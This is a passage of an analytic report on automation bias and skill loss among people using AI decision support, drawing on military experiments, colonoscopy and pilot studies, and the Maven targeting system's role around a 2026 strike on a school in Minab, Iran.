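The counts are calculated from the percentages and the total. The experiment was small, and the difference between the first two groups was only eight launches. Still, the behaviour fits the definition of automation bias better than anything in the other three experiments. The AI had used only the 25 indicators that the participants could see, so its warning added no evidence, but they followed it against the evidence they had.

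No group had a human adviser. People might have been just as ready to follow a general who had been right four times in a row. The problem would then be deference to any source with a good record. The task also differed from Petrov's. He had to report whether missiles were already in the air, while the participants had to predict an attack and could start a war themselves.

A single obvious error seems to have fixed the problem, which suggests that showing operators a bad failure before they start work could be an inexpensive form of training. But this evidence is limited, because the AI's advice in the final crisis was bad, so anyone who had stopped listening to it did well. The experiment had no matching test in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading. An officer who had stopped trusting the AI after one failure would do badly in such a test, and the Australian trainees'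 reaction to a first mistake suggests that trust can collapse quickly.

A better training exercise would show officers the machine failing in conditions where it tends to fail, and also detecting something they had missed. They would then have some basis for deciding when to follow its advice.

### More reliance or better reliance

Designers often propose that AI explain its recommendations, to counter both blind trust and blind distrust. The Pentagon, for example, requires its new missile-threat software to show its reasoning. The Israeli experiments seem to support this approach, since more detailed information removed the gap between the AI and the human officers. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanation features also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations.

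A closed gap means only that people treated the two sources alike. Soldiers may have approved more of the AI's good targets, or more of its targets regardless of quality. Shereshevsky describes the change in approval but does not claim that decisions became more accurate. The reluctance that explanations remove may have protected people when expected civilian harm was high.

Testing whether an explanation improves judgment requires explaining wrong recommendations as well as right ones. An explanation that helps should raise approval of sound targets and lower approval of unsound ones. If approval rises for both, the explanation is persuading people without improving their judgment. The 2026 experiment with separate verdicts for each type of data found something close to this, since the extra detail made people more likely to follow recommendations but no better at telling right ones from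 wrong ones.

The content of the explanation probably matters a great deal. The reader on Schneier on Security says the second Israeli experiment presented three pieces of source data for each strike. This is closer to provenance than to an account of how the AI reasoned, and an officer can do more with it. An officer can check another source to confirm that a phone was in a building on Tuesday, but has no useful way to check a statement that the model gave heavy weight to phone data.

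But the nuclear crisis experiment shows that access to the evidence isn't enough. Participants could see every indicator the AI had supposedly used, and almost a third of those with a previously reliable AI still launched. They had under two minutes to read 25 items, and a number with a recommendation was much easier to absorb.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that reached a similar conclusion. The designs that reduced automation bias most made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. So a display that has the officer enter a judgment first, then shows where the machine's output differs and on what evidence, seems more promising than one that adds a paragraph of justification under the answer. It would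 also take more time, and an army may have bought the software to save time.

### Whether two heads are better than one

None of these four experiments compared people using a good AI with both people alone and the AI alone. Researchers outside the military have made that comparison many times. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

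People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creative work such as writing. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no clear difference.

A person working with an AI can score between the AI alone and the person alone even by overriding the AI at random. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the person alone on 75%. If the person overrides the AI on a random tenth of the questions, the pair will be right 82% of the time. Overriding a wrong answer gains one correct answer and overriding a right answer loses one, so the person improves on the AI only if more than half of the overrides hit its mistakes. Since only one in ten of the AI's answers is wrong, this takes real skill at telling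 which ones they are.

The 2024 figures are out of date as a guide to what AI can do, because the experiments used systems from before mid-2023 and AI has since overtaken people at many tasks. This could make the pattern a bigger problem, since there will be more tasks where human overrides tend to do harm.

For lethal force, however, there are reasons to keep a person even if they don't improve on the AI's average performance. Many governments have ruled out leaving such decisions to AI alone, so the practical choice is often between a person with AI and a person without it. The pooled evidence favours the person with AI. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten minor targets but stops one attack on a hospital may also be well worth having, despite lowering the average score.

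The pooled results undermine the common assumption that adding a human can only make a system safer. The effect depends on whether the human has information the machine lacks. The officers who doubted the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did, because they had direct data from the sensors. A reviewer who sees only the machine's summary is in the same position as someone who overrides the machine at random.

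### Twelve minutes and twelve months

No participant in any of the experiments was tired from a night shift or making decisions that could get someone killed. The median cadet finished the West Point survey in 12 minutes, for a bonus of at most 0.1% of the marks in a course. The Australian trainees spent about 20 minutes at the screen, and some found the clips so slow that they felt no urgency.

The effect of those differences is unclear. With lives at stake, people may check more carefully, as the Israeli soldiers' caution about civilian harm suggests. They may also be frightened and short of time, which makes a confident answer from a machine more attractive. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes experimental evidence that US troops' willingness to work with AI depends on technical, operational and oversight considerations. Stated attitudes don't settle the question, though, because a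 person with sensible views about oversight can still approve a recommendation without checking it properly when tired.

Longer use of a machine probably makes over-reliance worse. In the nuclear experiment, four good calls by the machine were enough to change what some people did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The West Point and Australian machines were wrong half the time, which would keep people alert. A real system might be wrong once in a hundred cases, so an officer could go weeks without seeing a mistake.

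Volume also matters, because even careful reviewers who rarely follow wrong advice can approve many wrong targets when an AI produces targets quickly. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI that could produce fifty a day. Suppose 1% of those fifty are wrong, and reviewers follow wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets did, 8.3% of the time. They would approve about 15 wrong targets a year. At the public's rate of 18.2%, they would approve about 33. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the rates for real targeting.

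Reports from Gaza suggest that operational use can be very different from a survey. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites claims that the human check on a target lasted less than a minute, and attributes this to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue. The Israeli military describes its software as a tool for managing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

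Either account is compatible with the experiments on Israeli soldiers. A soldier who distrusts AI in a survey may approve its targets quickly on duty because a commander has set the threshold, the queue is long and refusals must be explained. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organisation's procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, even if the individual has no bias. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory and repeating their own test with sergeants, experienced officers and other branches of the armed forces.

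An army could use its own exercises to test whether reviewers get better or worse at catching the software's mistakes over time. Over several months, planners could slip a few known false targets into the reviewers' normal queue, along with real targets the software had missed, and compare how many the reviewers caught in the first week and in the last.

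## The loss of skill among people who rely on AI

The military experiments lasted minutes, but deskilling may take months or years. Much of the direct evidence of deskilling comes from hospitals, because they record how often doctors find what they are looking for, with and without AI.

### Polish doctors before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the live video.

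Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

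| Period | Examinations | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with its help | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of ability, but it would harm patients just as much.

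The study was observational, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, so the clinics used the free capacity for patients on waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel wall.

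Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload would explain why their later detection rates were lower both with and without AI. Deskilling would also explain this if the software only partly made up for the lost skill, and the figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

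*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises another, weaker objection, that two other measures did not fall significantly, which it considers hard to reconcile with real skill loss. But one of them, the average number of adenomas per examination, fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the main rate. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, was flat, but the doctors found so few that the data are compatible with a fall of nearly half.

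The Polish team said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. They were replying to critics including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter has the same title as the study.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

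| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by no more than 24%, at 95% confidence. The best estimate from Poland was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, but that estimate is uncertain enough that the two studies don't clearly contradict each other.

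The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software enough to lose skill, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

The less experienced doctors found more with AI. Afterwards their rate stayed somewhat above its starting point, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The software seems to have helped them without teaching them much. By then they had also gained well over a year of experience, so one might have expected them to improve anyway. The trial had no comparison group to show whether AI had held them back, and three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations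 in the last phase.

Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed 53 doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Unaided detection did not decline, and the better doctors kept improving. But Henry and East (2026) noticed that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of unaided patients and only 0.7% of those examined with AI (*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*). They suggest that the software may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that there were only 47 cancers, most of them too large for detection to depend on software, so the two groups of patients probably differed. Either way, a detection rate that counts every small growth as a success could hide a decline in finding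 dangerous ones.

The medical evidence for deskilling is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and it did not count the Norwegian and Japanese results, which suggest the opposite.

### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation piece by piece. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that this was true even of pilots who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that it is "flat-out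 intellectual work" to build a picture of where the aircraft is and keep updating it.

Manual skills can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach manually and concluded in *Flying the Needles* that automation erodes fine motor skills. Reasoning skills probably fade more, but the evidence for that comes mainly from Casner's study of 16 pilots. His team compared the pilots' performance at different levels of automation, not with their own earlier scores, so some of them may never have been good at the mental tasks.

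Losing reasoning skills matters for staff officers and analysts because nearly all of their work is mental. Casner's team thought pilots might keep these skills if they stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew. An analyst who predicts what the software will report may therefore lose less skill than one who waits for the answer.

### How reliance wears away skill

The likely process has four steps:

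1. People practise less, because the machine does the task.
2. They get less feedback on their own errors. An analyst who sees the software's answer first never finds out what he or she would have missed.
3. They have weaker grounds for challenging the machine, since they can no longer produce a good answer of their own to compare with its output.
4. Newcomers join a unit where the machine already does the task, and never acquire the skill. Eventually, nobody is left to teach it.

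*AI as Teammate* (2026) observes that each act of delegating a task to AI may be reasonable and efficient, and that the harm comes from many such acts adding up.

Experiments support parts of this process over short periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. People who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. These two groups had done about equally well beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. The AI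 users had missed some practice and perhaps got used to not trying, but they had not forgotten fractions in 15 minutes.

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* distinguishes deskilling from "never-skilling", in which trainees skip the work that would have taught them the skill, and "mis-skilling", in which people learn the AI's errors. Deskilling is the easiest to detect because a person's current score can be compared with an earlier one, which a trainee who never learned the skill doesn't have. Mis-skilling may be the most dangerous in a warning centre. An analyst who learned to recognise missiles from software that mistakes sunlit cloud for rocket exhaust would make the same mistake, and so would not catch the software's false alarms.

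### Military tasks and rare emergencies

Software can now do much of the work of sorting sensor data, combining reports and drafting assessments for analysts, and it can generate and compare courses of action for staff officers. But people who read hundreds of raw reports also learn which sources exaggerate and which sensors misfire, and they learn much less of this from finished summaries. Petrov's doubts about Oko came partly from hands-on work of this kind.

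People have to take over from the software when an enemy has jammed the network, or when events are so unlike the training data that the software's output is worthless. Both are most likely in the opening hours of a war, when the decisions are also hardest. An operator may have spent the preceding months doing little except agreeing with correct output, without practising the skills needed to take over. Patriot officers had lost some of their aircraft-tracking skills in a similar way by 2003, though the Army blamed narrow training rather than the software.

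Some tools still give people practice. Northrop Grumman's filter for missile warning would leave operators more than 40 tracks a day, probably the difficult ones, so their skill might even improve. The risk of losing skill is greater when software does a whole task, such as writing the complete assessment, and the person only approves it.

### Command judgment and moral judgment

Writers in military journals worry about the loss of a broader skill than detection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, base their argument on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it, by repeatedly deliberating and choosing. An officer who habitually accepts a machine's recommendation forms the wrong habit, and Ringquist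 and Thompson call the result moral deskilling. They think it could happen even if the AI made better and less biased decisions than the officer, because the harm is to the officer's character.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make a similar case about *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. They argue that this ability comes from education, experience and repeated independent judgment, and that commanders who constantly defer to software stop judging independently. They add that if many commanders use the same models, fewer of them will notice what the models miss.

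Neither article measures loss of skill in an armed force. Both rely on philosophy and research on how people treat machine advice. The studies of doctors and pilots tested much narrower skills. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite findings that people in high-stakes settings accept 60% to 80% of automated recommendations, even incorrect ones. That would be evidence of deference, but it doesn't show that judgment declines over the years. The West Point cadets also deferred far less.

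The argument is plausible, but it depends on officers getting a lot of useful practice without AI. Many spend most of their careers in peacetime and form their judgment in exercises, where a force can decide how much AI to allow. Practice also teaches little without feedback, and an officer may never learn whether a decision in war was right. An officer who seriously weighs three plans drafted by software may deliberate more than one who has spent the night writing a single plan. Ringquist and Thompson accept part of this. They support using AI and say that officers who routinely ignore useful tools may lack prudence.

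### AI as a trainer

AI can also build skill. An early-warning officer may face one serious false alarm in a career. An AI simulator could present fifty in a week, with causes such as sunlight on a sensor, a failed chip or data from a training exercise on a live screen, and explain each one after the officer had given an answer. It could also play an adversary who reacts to the officer's moves.

Evidence from civilian learning suggests that whether people lose skill depends on how they use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares two experiments with opposite results. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised students' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile,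 and that most of the gain remained a week later. The students who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. An AI system that trains officers should therefore make them commit to a judgment before it gives an explanation. There would still be a risk of mis-skilling, since officers would learn the system designers' idea of a crisis, which a real enemy may not share.

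Some skills are also no longer worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors who let software spot growths pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about what they find. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots. They think the shift becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

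Armed forces have limited training hours, so a workable rule is to maintain the skills people need to discover that the software has failed. A staff officer can probably stop formatting supply tables by hand, but an analyst must still be able to notice when a missile report conflicts with sensor data.

### How a force could test for loss

Testing people only while they use AI can't show whether their unaided skill has declined. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they did later without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice without it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds that unaided tests should use cases matched for difficulty and compare each person's score with their own earlier performance.

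A force would need to record that baseline before introducing the software. It would also need a comparison group that didn't have the software yet, which the Polish study lacked. For example, 80 analysts could each classify 50 tracks unaided, half of them could then get the AI, and all 80 could take a matched test a year later.

| Group | Unaided, before | Unaided, a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
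| 40 analysts who use AI | 80% | 74% | −6 points |
| 40 analysts without AI | 80% | 78% | −2 points |

The second test was evidently a little harder, or something else made everyone worse, so the loss due to AI is about 4 points rather than 6. Each score is based on 2,000 answers, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The margin would be wider if some analysts declined much more than others. The true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 7 points. A force that tested only a dozen people could easily fail to detect a loss of this size.

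Suppose also that the first group scores 90% on the second test when the AI is on. They would then do better on average than the comparison group unless the AI was unavailable at least three-quarters of the time (0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 74 = 78). A loss of 4 points is therefore a poor reason to reject the software, though it does justify continued practice without it if outages are likely to come during an attack.

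An announced exam could miss the kind of decline that Budzyń and colleagues suspect. If the Polish doctors had just stopped looking as hard, they might still have performed as well as ever while being graded. A force should therefore also score people during ordinary shifts with the software off, using recorded or simulated data so that real warnings don't depend on how well they do.

The remedy depends on the kind of loss the tests reveal. Experienced analysts whose skills have declined need to resume practice without the AI. Newcomers have no earlier scores, so a force would have to compare their scores with those of previous intakes at the same stage. It might also have newcomers learn the task unaided before they get the software. To detect mis-skilling, in which analysts learn the AI's mistakes, it could check whether analysts working alone make those mistakes more often than analysts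 who trained without the AI. More practice on the software's own labels would make mis-skilling worse, so these analysts would need cases that people had verified independently.

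## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting software, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first morning, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The war is a rare chance to see AI decision support used at full operational speed. But the Pentagon has not released its investigation of the strike, so much of the account depends on officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

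### From sensor data to a strike order

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's work in Iran at a Palantir conference in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. ABC 17 News covers a demonstration he gave in a Palantir video. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, list the functions of software of this kind. Together, these accounts suggest the following sequence:

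1. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data.
2. It combines them into a "common operating picture", a shared display of where enemy and friendly forces are.
3. It identifies possible targets and puts them into a workflow for military leaders to consider.
4. It works out which unit is best placed to strike, and suggests how to attack and with which munitions.
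5. A commander decides whether to strike.
6. Software can then write the order in the correct format and send it to the unit.

Stanley said people had previously done this work across eight or nine separate systems. The New York Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model, Claude, works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest, but does not directly create targets.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command and the war in Iran, has said that humans will always decide what to shoot and when. Pentagon officials add that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. The commander's decision is therefore the main point of human approval, although analysts work on the target beforehand. The commander sees a target that already has a label, a proposed weapon and a unit ready to fire. If the label is wrong, the later steps may not reveal the error, because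 the choice of weapon and unit depends on the target's location and recorded function, whether or not the record is correct.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), report that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The gain took time, and the corps's first test of Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied the corps's use of Maven in 2024.

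The comparison measures how many people it took to run the process, not how often they chose the right target or how many civilians died. The two staffs also worked nineteen years apart, and better communications and digital records would have saved some labour without any AI. The ratio may not apply to a campaign like the one in Iran, because the Army's process mainly serves artillery and missiles, and CSET describes planning for air strikes as significantly more complex.

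Some of the missing 1,980 people probably copied information between systems, and nobody should want that work back. But each person who handled a report also had a chance to notice something odd about it. A force that cuts its staff by 99% has to build in other ways to notice such problems.

By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. In March, the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding.

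### A thousand targets in a day

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes counted in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (Chatham House, 2026) quotes Cooper's claim that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

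A single commander approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would have had an average of 86 seconds for each. Ten commanders sharing the work around the clock would have had about 14 minutes. The time available to the staff depends on how many people reviewed targets and when. The staff numbers below are invented, but the figure of 20 people was chosen to match the XVIII Airborne Corps.

| When staff review the targets | Staff and hours | Targets | Staff time per target |
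|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 20 people, 12 hours each | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| On the first day | 100 people, 12 hours each | 1,000 | 72 minutes |
| During the 30 days before | 20 people, 8 hours a day | 1,000 | 4.8 hours |
| During the rest of the first month | 20 people, 12 hours a day | 414 a day | 35 minutes |

If two people check each target separately, each of them gets half the time.

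The third row is probably closest to how the first day's list was compiled. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, US officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack. So the pace of the first day doesn't by itself show that anyone approved a target in seconds. For a target on an old list, it matters more when somebody last checked that its record was still accurate. The time pressure could have been worse later in the month, when staff had to find and review new targets during the war.

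Nobody has published measured review times for this war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and that "mistakes will be made". A vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign asked in Malay Mail (2026) how much people were reviewing the specific targets on such lists. Both have long argued for tighter limits on military AI, but the arithmetic supports their concern if the staff was anywhere near as small as the one that made Maven famous.

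### The strike on the school

The strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school at about 10:45 a.m., according to the provincial governor. Counts of the dead differ. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports at least 157 killed, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

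The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. President Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawk cruise missiles, but no US official has offered evidence for that. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* analysed images and found that at least one American Tomahawk had hit the cluster of buildings. It counted at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

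The site appeared in US military databases as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school stood next to a military complex, and its site seems to have been part of that complex earlier. Two accounts explain why nobody corrected the record in time:

- **Ignored warnings:** three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Reed (2026), in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*, relates. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that these alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development software, and that officers passed over them for "expediency".
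- **A lost note:** the Los Angeles Times reported that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from an intelligence analyst and computer systems that did not exchange data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the note as identifying one of the targets as a school.

Both accounts could be true, but they describe different faults. In CNN's account, the warnings reached people who could act on them but who chose to go ahead with the strike. In the Los Angeles Times account, somebody knew at least part of the truth, but the people planning the strike never received that information. The warnings CNN described were also more general, because they were about the age of the intelligence and did not single out a school.

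The Pentagon's full report might settle this. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. An official blamed the later delay on the need to examine failures that went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", and that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The findings were still unpublished in late November.

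### What AI contributed

US officials have confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify potential targets in the operation as a whole, according to *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Its role in this strike is less certain. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, not AI (Albergotti, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision (both reported in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

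These reports conflict less than they seem to. If analysts had entered the site years earlier as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven could have "recommended" it by matching that record to an available missile. Humans would then have made both the original mistake and the final decision. It would be different if a model had misclassified recent images of the school as a military building, because a person might have recognised the school. No published evidence suggests that this happened.

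Opinio Juris argues that asking only whether AI mistook the school for a military target is too narrow, because AI is one part of a larger system of databases, staff and procedures, and a fault anywhere in it can kill people. This is persuasive as an account of the strike, but knowing what the software did still matters, since engineers can't repair a fault they haven't located. The military doesn't always keep the records needed to find out. Tech Policy Press writes that when the Pentagon was asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part.

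### Bad data, haste or trust in the machine

Bad data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. A staff of 2,000 working from the same database would have seen the same entry, and people made similar mistakes long before Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. But the Minab school had a website and had been online for years, so someone who compared the entry with public sources probably would not have been misled.

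Haste may also have contributed to the error, if CNN's sources are right that officers skipped the new checks for expediency. But the intelligence was years old, so there had been plenty of time to check it before the final weeks. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy, to which the site supposedly belonged, had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. The hurry at the end therefore resulted partly from earlier decisions about what analysts should watch. Because a naval base can't move like a mobile missile launcher, officers who doubted the record could have left the site off the first day's list and checked it, though they might have lost the chance to catch people inside by surprise.

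There is less evidence that people trusted the machine too much. O'Connor lists "an over-reliance on AI" among the causes given in media reports, but no public account describes an officer who had reason to doubt the target and deferred to Maven anyway. In CNN's version, the software correctly warned that the intelligence was old, and people overruled it, apparently because they were in a hurry rather than because they distrusted machines. Officers may still have trusted the database too much, perhaps because a clean modern display makes an old record look current, but this is a guess that only testimony could confirm.

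A better tool could help most with the bad data. It could show the age of each record beside the target, search public sources for signs of civilian use, and compare old satellite images with new ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 records are dangerously out of date, and that a tool flags 8 of those 10 along with 10% of the sound ones. Analysts would have 107 records to re-examine. At two hours per record, 20 people could finish in about 11 hours, compared with 100 hours for the whole list. Two bad records would remain among the 893 the tool did not flag.

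The same tool would save time for staff who wanted to check targets, but it couldn't make a commander wait. If CNN's account is right, the military already had alerts about old intelligence, and they failed. A stronger design would keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named person had either verified it again or signed a decision to proceed without verification. Skipping the check would then take more effort than it did in February. Commanders would also need to accept in advance that some targets would be left out of the first wave of strikes.

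A tool cannot stop people from trusting it too much. Analysts who saw Maven flag a hundred records might assume that the other 893 were safe, a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of a warning to mean there is no problem.

### The changes to Maven and the September hearing

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source data about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

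The open-source data may be the most valuable of these changes, because it doesn't come from the database that was wrong. A model that reassessed the Minab entry using only that database would probably have reproduced the error. But Maven can't correct errors in the military's authoritative intelligence databases. An analyst who discovers a school through Maven still needs someone else to correct the record, and until then the error remains for anyone who uses the database outside Maven. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect wrong or outdated intelligence to cause deadly mistakes.

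Most of the people whose job was to raise such problems have gone. A Pentagon programme launched in 2022 to reduce civilian harm called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year, although some of them may have an interest in defending it. Besides finding a school on a map, which software can do, a team with standing in the headquarters can argue for delaying the strike.

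Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm had often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing tasks can repeat that error faster. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He also says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't build them. The changes to Maven suggest that companies can build such features quickly once a customer wants them.

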